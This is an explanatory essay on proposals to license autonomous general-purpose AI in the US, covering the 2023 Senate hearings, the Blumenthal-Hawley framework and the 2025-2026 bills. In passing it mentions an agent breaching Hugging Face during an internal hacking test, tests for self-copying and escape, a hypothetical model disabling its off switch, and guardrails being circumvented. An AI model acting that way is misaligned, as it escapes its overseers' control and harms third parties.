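# Licensing autonomous general-purpose AI before deployment, and the agencies proposed to do it

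## What a license for an AI system would be

A license is permission from a public body to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A surgeon needs one before operating, and an aircraft maker needs one, called a certificate, before selling a new kind of plane. If AI systems required licenses, a company that trained, released or ran a covered system without one would break the law, even if the system never hurt anybody. In 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an AI framework. Its first pillar, according to a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Congress had not enacted such a regime by December 2026.

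### Models, weights and agents

Suppose a freight company wants software, which it calls Porter, to run its shipping desk. It pays a developer, the organization that trained a large AI model, to use that model, and connects the model to the company's email, booking accounts and bank. Porter reads a customer's message, compares carriers, books a truck and pays the invoice. When a carrier changes the layout of its website, Porter writes a small program to handle the new layout. Porter is an agent, which means a model with the tools, permissions and task that somebody has given it. The freight company is the agent operator.

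Porter runs on a model defined by its weights, the numbers set during training. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal to approve AI models much as the US government approves aircraft, notes that the weights amount to a single computer file, and that anyone who obtains it is as well placed as if they had trained the model themselves. Porter's developer keeps the file on its own servers. The freight company sends requests to those servers through an application programming interface (API), and the developer can monitor the requests and cut a customer off. If the developer had published the weights, it could not monitor or cut off anyone running a copy.

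A legislator therefore has to specify which act needs permission. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, names three acts that could require it: training a model, releasing its weights, and opening API access to it. A law that covered only the release of weights would not apply to Porter.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. Salvador's examples in 2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1, which newer models have long since surpassed. Generality is the breadth of tasks and fields in which a system is competent. Autonomy is how far a system pursues goals through many steps without human direction. A system can have one without the other. A thermostat runs all winter without help, but it only controls temperature.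 A chatbot with no tools can discuss subjects as different as tax law and boiler repair, but it relies on a person to act on what it writes. Porter has a good deal of both generality and autonomy.

### What a license adds to registration, testing, certification and liability

Governments already draw most of these distinctions for human workers. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) describes registration as a process in which workers give the state their name, address and a list of services, without having to prove they are qualified. Under state certification, only people who have met a standard may use a particular title, but anyone may do the work. Under licensing, only people who hold a license may do the work.

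If the law required only registration, Porter's developer would file a description of its model and start selling it the same day. The agency would know that the model exists but would have no grounds to refuse it. Certification by a private body would add some evidence. An auditing firm might test the model and award a seal, which the freight company's insurer might require. But a developer that skipped the audit could still sell to less careful customers.

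Liability, unlike a license, would let Porter go on the market before any legal review. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for harm that an AI system causes through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it, according to the National Law Review. Under the bill, if Porter broke into a competitor's account to look at its prices, the competitor could sue Porter's developer. The threat of a lawsuit may well make the developer more careful.

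Mandatory testing is the requirement closest to a license, and a single clause in a bill can turn one into the other. One example is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release for a 30-day evaluation, which the government could extend by another 30 days. Deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, which makes the requirement a license in substance rather than only a testing rule. If the government failed to finish on time, the developer could deploy anyway, so a missed deadline would have the same effect as approval.

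In practice, a permission is a license if a public body can refuse it, whatever the statute calls it. The National Governors Association gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", who cannot lawfully do certain work without the certificate and so effectively holds a license. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, defines a license to include a permit, certificate, approval, charter, registration, or any other form of agency permission.

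Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get their right to operate from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports. The Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition of a license covers only permissions from an agency, and the Act does not count Congress as one. Only the smaller companies' charters would therefore be licenses under that definition, although both kinds of charter would do the same job.

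American drug law shows why legislators sometimes want companies to get permission before selling a product. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company checked a new liquid form of a strep medicine for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died before government inspectors had recovered the rest, Salvador recounts. A year later Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The comparison with AI is limited because chemists in 1937 knew how to test for a poison, while nobody can list everything to test for in a system like Porter.

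### Why autonomy and generality together

Regulators usually deal with a hazardous product by listing what can go wrong. They can do this for an autopilot, which acts on its own but only through the controls of a plane, because engineers know what bad flying looks like. A chatbot can address any subject, but a person has to read its answer and act on it, and the law can hold that person responsible. Neither safeguard applies to a system that both acts on its own and works in any field. Told to cut shipping costs, such a system might guess a carrier's password or fix prices with another firm's agent, without any person choosing either step. The first is a computer crime and the second an antitrust matter, and a freight regulator would have listed neither. The usual argument for licensing these systems is that their own actions can cause harm in fields nobody named beforehand, so a public body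 should question the developer before the system runs.

There is some evidence for the worry. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation. Because the agent had been asked to hack, this is weaker evidence than if it had turned to crime while booking trucks. The breach also complicates the design of a license. OpenAI had not released the model, so a license required only for public release would not have applied.

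Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They point out that the line between development and deployment blurs, because thieves can steal a model before its launch and developers test models on crowdworkers and their own staff well before public release. They suggest a license for development as a possible complement to one for deployment. They would limit licensing to the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. If Porter runs on an ordinary model and can spend no more than a shipping budget, it falls far short of that threshold.

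Under Nebraska's rules for human occupations, which the National Governors Association quotes, a license is the most appropriate form of regulation when the potential harm to the public is serious enough to justify restricting entry, practitioners work too independently to be closely supervised, the scope of the work is clear enough to distinguish it from other regulated work, and most of the acts involved are not ones that anyone may perform. A highly autonomous and capable agent clearly meets the first two conditions. It fails the third because a general-purpose system has no clear scope of work, and it is doubtful that it meets the fourth if it mostly writes emails and code, which anyone may do. The broad capability that makes a license attractive therefore also makes it hard to say what the license is for. One solution is to define the covered systems by their size or measured capability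 rather than by their line of work, as Salvador's scheme does, starting from the amount of computation used in training.

### The steps of a licensing scheme

A licensing scheme has seven steps: scope, application, evidence, decision, conditions, monitoring and withdrawal. Under Salvador's proposal, the model that Porter runs on would go through them roughly as follows.

1. The scope takes in any model that a developer plans to train with more than some large amount of computation.
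2. The developer applies before training begins, and the regulator's authorization to train records a timeline, estimates of how capabilities will grow, and security measures.
3. During training, the regulator lists its requirements for lawful deployment and the developer plans experiments to meet each one; the results are the evidence. (Mark and Scher speak here of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.)
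4. The regulator checks the results against the list and decides.
5. If the model passes, it gets a deployment card that states the conditions of lawful use.
6. The developer keeps up the required safety and security measures after deployment, and the regulator monitors.
7. The regulator can take the permission back, for a time (suspension) or for good (revocation).

The Administrative Procedure Act defines "licensing" to include suspending, revoking or limiting a license as well as granting or denying one.

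Older industries go through the same sequence on different schedules. A drug company studies a compound's dosing and toxicity, tests it in trials on thousands of patients, and files an application, which a review team at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes six to ten months to decide. Monitoring continues once the drug is on sale. An aircraft maker submits a design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tests prototypes on the ground and in the air, and obtains one certificate for the design and another for manufacturing it. The agency continues to oversee the maker while the planes fly. A reactor builder needs a construction permit and then a separate operating license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and must include features that prevent accidents once the plant is built.

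The reactor's two permissions are closest to what Anderljung and colleagues have in mind, since a half-built reactor and a half-trained model both raise questions before they enter service. Drug approval is a looser parallel because an approved drug remains the same molecule, while Porter's developer can retrain the model next month and leave the freight company with a different system under the same name. To address this, the American AI Security Act requires a new review when a developer deploys a model after substantial modifications, but someone must still decide which modifications are substantial.

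### US law in December 2026

No US federal law requires a license to train or release a general-purpose AI model. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, late November 2026), a lawyer's survey, reviews the congressional proposals for audits, incident reports and evaluations before deployment and finds that none has become law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, December 2, 2026) still describes states regulating without comprehensive federal legislation.

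Federal policy in 2026 leaned away from licensing. Some administration officials had publicly likened their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But the order President Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. Tech Policy Press reads the order as forbidding the FDA approach, but the disclaimer covers only that section. It does not bind Congress, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have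 by law.

The Commerce Department seems to have used some of that existing authority in the same month. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports a letter requiring export licenses for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. Mills writes for a small trade site, so the report deserves some caution. If it is right, the federal government already requires a license for particular AI models, but only for export, not for training or domestic release.

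California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws that require developers to disclose information but not to get approval before deployment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

Several of the federal bills would let an official stop an AI system but would not require anyone to get permission before starting one. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development or use when it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, was still reworking it at the end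 of November. Jayapal's charter plan is much closer to a true license because it would also require federal approval before high-risk systems are released, but it is a framework that she has not introduced as a bill. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027. The National Law Review reports that they are divided over licensing itself and that anything they agree on would face the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a likely presidential veto.

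## The 2023 Senate hearings and the call for a licensing agency

Much of the American debate over AI licenses goes back to a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law invited three witnesses. Sam Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, which had launched ChatGPT six months earlier. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had founded AI companies and become a well-known critic of the industry. Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

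Blumenthal chaired the session, and Hawley was the subcommittee's senior Republican. Neither mentioned a license in his opening statement. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman and Marcus both backed a federal agency that would license powerful AI models during the nearly three-hour hearing, as did Senators Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

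### What Altman asked for

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would impose. Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the license. He would also set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who could say whether a model met the standards.

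Graham had already compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. He thought, and Altman agreed, that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its license, since that would give the company a reason to be careful.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computation used to train a model, which the government would have to adjust as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him, he gave two examples: a model that could help create novel biological agents, and a model that can influence a person's behavior or beliefs. A laboratory could at least design a test for the biological threshold. The persuasion threshold is so broad that it would probably have covered GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model,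 since even an advertising slogan can influence behavior.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the license for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for the models that existed then. AGI loosely means AI that can match people across most kinds of work, and he said getting close to it might take a long time. He also wanted lighter rules for startups, independent researchers and open-source projects.

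Altman's written statement was weaker than his spoken answers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold, together with incentives to comply. Because of the "or", Congress could have passed a registration law with no power to refuse anyone and claimed to be following his written advice, even though the law would have lacked what Graham liked about the proposal.

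### Marcus and the drug-approval model

Marcus modeled his proposal on the FDA. Before a company released a product to something like 100 million people, outside scientists would review it, and the company would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms. After release, an agency would monitor the product and could recall it. Marcus thought this needed a cabinet-level organization because there were so many risks and so much technical information to follow, though he said more than once that he was no expert on designing agencies.

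Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, distinguished research from deployment. Two months earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he told Hawley that the moratorium he cared about was on deployment, until developers had good safety cases. He suggested that a company could first release a product to a million or ten million people and find the problems while they were still small. On paper, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a broader license than Marcus did. It would have applied to development as well as release, and Altman told Hawley that models should pass safety standards even before training.

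Marcus also cited Auto-GPT as an example of an autonomous system. Somebody outside OpenAI had built this open-source software within weeks of the company's recent release of plugins for ChatGPT, and it let a model use the internet and work with source code. Marcus said it frightened him, and that an external agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such software.

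His own threshold, the number of users, fits this example badly. It is a reasonable measure of danger for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because each additional user might follow that advice. But an agent with internet access can do serious damage while working for one person. And when volunteers publish a program like Auto-GPT, there may be no company to write the safety case or carry out a recall.

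### Montgomery's case for regulating uses

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself, an approach IBM called "precision regulation." The law would define which uses are high-risk and apply the strictest rules to those. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to test the system for bias and other harms and attest that they had done so. The freight company that runs Porter would have few duties while Porter booked trucks, but if it used the same model to choose among job applicants, it would have to test the model for bias.

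A banking regulator already knows what unfair lending looks like and can act now, while a new agency would spend years hiring staff. Montgomery pointed out that a company that discriminates in lending is already responsible, whether it used software or a loan officer.

Hirono objected that the same chatbot can write a joke or produce material for an election fraud, so she did not see how a law could classify it by use. The objection is even stronger for an agent, because the operator may not know in advance what tasks the agent will take on. When Porter starts writing its own programs, for example, the freight company is using it for software development without having decided to.

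Montgomery's opposition to a license also softened under questioning, until she and Altman disagreed mostly about where to start. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for AI, she answered "I don't think so," but she allowed that some AI tools might need a license. She agreed with Senator Chris Coons that the existing regulators were short of resources and legal powers. Later she told Senator Cory Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine a need for a specialized agency.

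### The senators' own doubts

Hawley was the most skeptical of an agency. He said that regulators usually end up controlled by the companies they oversee, and he asked why Congress should not just create a federal right of action, a law guaranteeing that anyone harmed by generative AI could sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley questioned whether the courts were slower than Congress.

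They were partly discussing different kinds of harm. Lawsuits work tolerably well when a victim can show who caused a loss and the defendant can pay for it, but less well for the kind of harm Altman's biological threshold was meant to prevent, where no payment afterwards would be adequate.

Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, doubted that creating an agency would be enough, though he did not object to one in principle. He said Congress could set up ten agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He could think of five regulatory failures for every success, and he counted the FDA among the agencies with failures.

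Welch was readier to act. He had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and needed a standing commission to do it, like those it had created for the railroads and the stock market. Two days after the hearing, he and Senator Michael Bennet reintroduced the Digital Platform Commission Act. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bill would have created an independent regulator for the technology industry, charged with promoting competition, consumer protection and the public interest. Deciding whether an AI model was safe to release would have been one of the commission's many tasks, since it would also have dealt with social media companies. Welch also liked the idea of a license, and told the witnesses that nobody should build an AI system without one, just as nobody builds a reactor without one.

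Reactions outside the Senate were split. BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) quotes Florian Douetteau, head of the software company Dataiku, who supported licensing but said the hard part would be keeping the process as fast as the technology. Alex Ratner, a professor who also runs an AI company, called Altman's proposal self-serving, and Tim Sweeney of Epic Games compared a license to write code with a license to speak.

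### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The subcommittee met again on July 25, four days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Russell opened with a problem he had researched for a decade, which is how people can keep power forever over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). This question concerns autonomy far more than any particular use of AI. In a summary, the law firm Crowell & Moring found "bipartisan unanimity" about regulating the technology.

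On September 8, Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework. The text is only five paragraphs long and appears in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

The first paragraph, on licensing, covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body. As conditions of a license, they would give the body information about their models and maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general, a position both senators had held. It would also study AI's effects on the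 economy, including employment.

The paragraph ends by proposing strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to limit capture and the "revolving door," the movement of people between an agency and the companies it regulates. This answers part of Hawley's complaint from May.

The two senators' framework would let both the oversight body and private citizens sue AI companies when their systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that the law recognizes. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. It would also prohibit certain harms, such as sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Hawley had presented lawsuits as an alternative to an agency, but the framework proposed both.

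The remaining paragraphs have less to do with licensing. Export controls and sanctions would keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose their models' training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would run a public database that included serious incidents. Companies using AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer them human review. Generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

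### Where the framework drew its line

The senators made a bold choice in using GPT-4 as their example of what to license. Altman had said in May that licensing was for future systems, and he was already selling GPT-4 when they named it four months later.

But the framework's scope depended on a system's sophistication and use, not its autonomy. If Porter runs on a model like GPT-4, the model's developer needs a license, and would need the same one if every customer used the model only to polish emails. The freight company that gives Porter a bank account and the freedom to act does not need a license, because it has not developed a model. The developer of Auto-GPT, which ran on someone else's model, probably would not have needed one either, although Auto-GPT was the system Marcus wanted an agency to examine. A facial recognition program would be covered, even though it does one narrow task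 and takes no actions on its own. There are good civil-liberties reasons to regulate facial recognition, but they differ from the reasons to worry about an unsupervised agent.

The senators also left "sophisticated" undefined. They gave GPT-4 as an example but specified no amount of computation or list of capabilities. GPT-4 was near the frontier in September 2023, but a rule that still used it as the standard in 2026 would cover many models that are not considered especially dangerous.

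A more serious gap is that the text lists no grounds on which the oversight body could refuse a license. Although the heading refers to a licensing regime, the text describes companies registering and never states that training or releasing a model without a license would be illegal. The conditions require a company to have a testing program but don't require its model to pass the tests. A developer could test a model thoroughly, find that it could copy itself onto other computers, file the result with the oversight body, and still meet the testing condition. Altman's plan was stricter on this point because a model had to pass before deployment.

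The text also seems to license companies rather than models, which leaves open whether a licensed company would need permission for its next model. It sets no deadline for decisions and does not mention suspension or revocation, although Graham and Altman had agreed in May that an agency must be able to take a license away. These details determine whether a license has any effect, but it would be unfair to judge a five-paragraph outline as a finished statute. Blumenthal said he had "no pride of authorship" and wanted criticism.

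### The witnesses respond

Blumenthal and Hawley presented the framework at a hearing on September 12, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported it and urged the senators to require licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses, under an independent agency with real powers. He also asked for "safety brakes", which he compared to household circuit breakers, on AI that runs critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid. The senators had used the same phrase to mean giving people notice and human review. Smith's version suits autonomous systems better, because a right to appeal does little to help people after a system has shut down their water supply.

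According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Smith proposed in his written testimony that the rules match how companies build and sell AI. Different firms in the supply chain would have different duties to know their customers, the cloud services involved and the content AI produces. This improves on the framework's licensing paragraph by giving duties to the businesses between the developer and the public.

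William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less enthusiastic about licensing. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing, but he dismissed uncontrollable AGI as science fiction, arguing that people will always decide how much power to give a model. He added that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. Altman had argued nearly the opposite in May, saying that the United States could set workable international standards, partly because so few suppliers make competitive chips. Nvidia was the leading supplier of those chips, so Dally had an obvious interest in the question, though he could still be right. If he was, a US license would bind American companies but would not cover many foreign ones.

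Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, criticized the approach as too weak. Crowell & Moring report that he called audits, assessments, certifications and similar compliance duties "half-measures" that let lawmakers believe they have done enough. He argued that legislators who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist at all. A licensing agency can address that question if it has the power to refuse a license. But the conditions in Blumenthal and Hawley's draft were mostly programs and audits, so his criticism had some force.

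### Why no licensing law followed

Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. A year after the announcement, AGORA still listed the framework as proposed but not enacted.

The simplest explanation for why no licensing law followed is that the senators had agreed only on an outline, while a statute needs definitions. Everybody at the hearings wanted some sort of regulation, which made the agreement look deeper than it was. Altman wanted to license future systems by their capabilities, Marcus wanted to review products by their number of users, and Montgomery wanted to regulate uses. Any bill would have disappointed at least two of them. It would also have needed a budget large enough to satisfy Blumenthal and protections against regulatory capture strong enough to satisfy Hawley.

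The politics then moved away from licensing. On May 8, 2025, Altman returned to the Senate, this time before the Commerce Committee, along with Smith and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Tech Policy Press reported that they urged a hands-off approach to AI and described this as a marked change of position for Altman and some of the others. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, attacked European-style rules. Fortune (2025) recalled Altman's earlier call for a licensing agency and described the new hearing as about winning the race to dominate AI. The blogger thezvi noted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had included in its budget proposal a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models and systems.

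After Altman changed his position, supporters of licensing could no longer point out that the best-known company in the industry was asking to be licensed. But the change cannot explain why Congress failed to act in 2023 and 2024, since he publicly supported licensing when the senators wrote their framework.

Altman's change of position was partly consistent with his earlier reasoning. When Welch asked in 2023 what could go wrong with an agency, the first danger Altman named was that it might slow American companies down and let China or somebody else get ahead. He treated that as a risk to manage while building a licensing agency, but by 2025 the race with China was the main subject of the hearing. The timing is harder to reconcile, because Altman had justified licensing by the greater power of future systems, so his argument for it should have grown stronger as the models improved. Hawley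 and Blumenthal continued their efforts and introduced their own AI bill in 2025.

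## Approval before release or a power to block afterwards

Hawley and Blumenthal's framework left open what happens to a finished model while the government is still deciding, and the bill they introduced in September 2025 had to address this. A requirement for approval before release keeps the model off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas a blocking power lets the developer release it unless a regulator or a court stops it.

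Suppose Porter's developer finishes a new model on March 1, but the agency is so short of staff that nobody opens the file until June. If release requires approval, the freight company has to keep using the old model until at least June, whereas it can have the new one on March 2 if the agency only has the power to block a model afterwards.

Requiring approval before release also moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. The developer has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas a regulator trying to block a model has to show that it is dangerous enough. When the evidence is too weak to show either, the model is held back under the approval rule but stays on sale under the blocking rule. Evidence about a new AI model is usually weak, so the choice between the two rules may decide more cases than the wording of the safety standard.

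### A federal test without a pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill from two senators, would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

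Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes the bill as requiring testing and approval before deployment, and quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." The bill's text is milder, because no section sets a passing grade or requires the Secretary of Energy to approve anything. The department would test how likely a system is to escape control, deceive its operators or help an adversary build weapons, and would give the developer a formal report. If Porter's model tried to disable its own off switch during the tests, the developer could still release it after receiving the report.

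Ball still has a point, because the bill doesn't define what it means to "participate" and sets no deadline for the tests. A Secretary who disliked a model could argue that its developer had not finished participating. With fines starting at $1 million a day, few companies would risk launching anyway. A developer stuck in an ordinary backlog would face the same uncertainty.

The senators left the decision about licenses for later. Within 360 days the Secretary would send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing first makes sense if nobody yet knows what standard a model should have to meet, but models released in the meantime would be tested without having to meet one.

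### The FRONTIER Act's expiring orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed American proposal for a blocking power. It was introduced on July 23, 2026, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The bill would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department, but it would not license their models. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the department would have no power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous. The bill would, however, license the outside organizations that assess the largest developers.

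Developers could release a new model as soon as they had published a report on it. To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

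An order would work as follows.

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip the notice but must explain why in writing.
2. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
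3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model off, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding on the facts as they then stand.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but could not challenge a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. So the Secretary can act quickly, for a short time, without asking a judge. If the Secretary then does nothing, the model returns to the market even if it is dangerous, whereas an approval rule keeps even a safe model off the market until an official acts.

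The power to block has an advantage over a license required only for public release because it also covers development and internal use. It could in principle have applied to the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, but it is much less clear whether that breach threatened a billion dollars of damage.

The bill also has a gap. Outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but the emergency power can be used only if the risk is imminent. A model could therefore fail the assessment and remain on sale because nobody could show that the risk was imminent.

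None of the reported changes in Trahan's rewrite would require permission before release, so that default seems unlikely to change. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the rewrite would leave stricter state laws in force, expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

### The proposals of fall 2026

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the harm was foreseeable and imminent and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The damage and casualty thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but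 the list of causes is shorter.

The more important difference is who has to go to court. The Commerce Department could stop a model under the FRONTIER Act, leaving the developer to sue afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before the model was stopped, and no other agency could suspend it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the House bill, according to CNA.

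A judge is some protection against an official who wants to punish a company. Anthropic had reason to think about that, since Washington had forced it to suspend two models in June. But The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic would also be one of the companies regulated. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls the text an early, private draft and adds that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused a billion dollars in damage or widespread deaths. The lack of such incidents would not by itself rule out an order, because the test concerns future harm, but it suggests that a judge would rarely see a case with an obvious precedent.

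In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed a revived safety bill from Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz among those that lawmakers had announced but not introduced. The News International describes it only as a bill on catastrophic risks, so it is unclear whether it would require approval before release or let the government block a system afterwards.

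Two House proposals followed in November. The American AI Security Act combines the two rules, because its NSA review works like approval until the government misses its deadline. According to MeriTalk, the review would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, argues that outside testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government in this work.

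Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have outlined a SAFE AI Act that would include a power to block models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes safety frameworks, civil penalties and an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." However, Maloy said that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which sounds like an argument for approval.

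The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is far stricter than any of these. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would stop anyone from training, modifying or newly deploying systems above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. If a later Congress declined to fund the department, the pause would continue. Jayapal's charter framework has the same default for high-risk systems.

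Current federal law is at the other extreme. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, makes the government's 30-day early look at a model voluntary and expressly does not authorize a mandatory license. The framework gives the government no power to block a model's release, even if it finds something alarming during those 30 days.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard | If the government does nothing |
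|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department tests; nobody approves | Take part and hand over materials; no pass mark | Unclear, since the tests have no deadline |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Developer volunteers a covered frontier model | Developer | None for release | Release |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release; existing orders expire |
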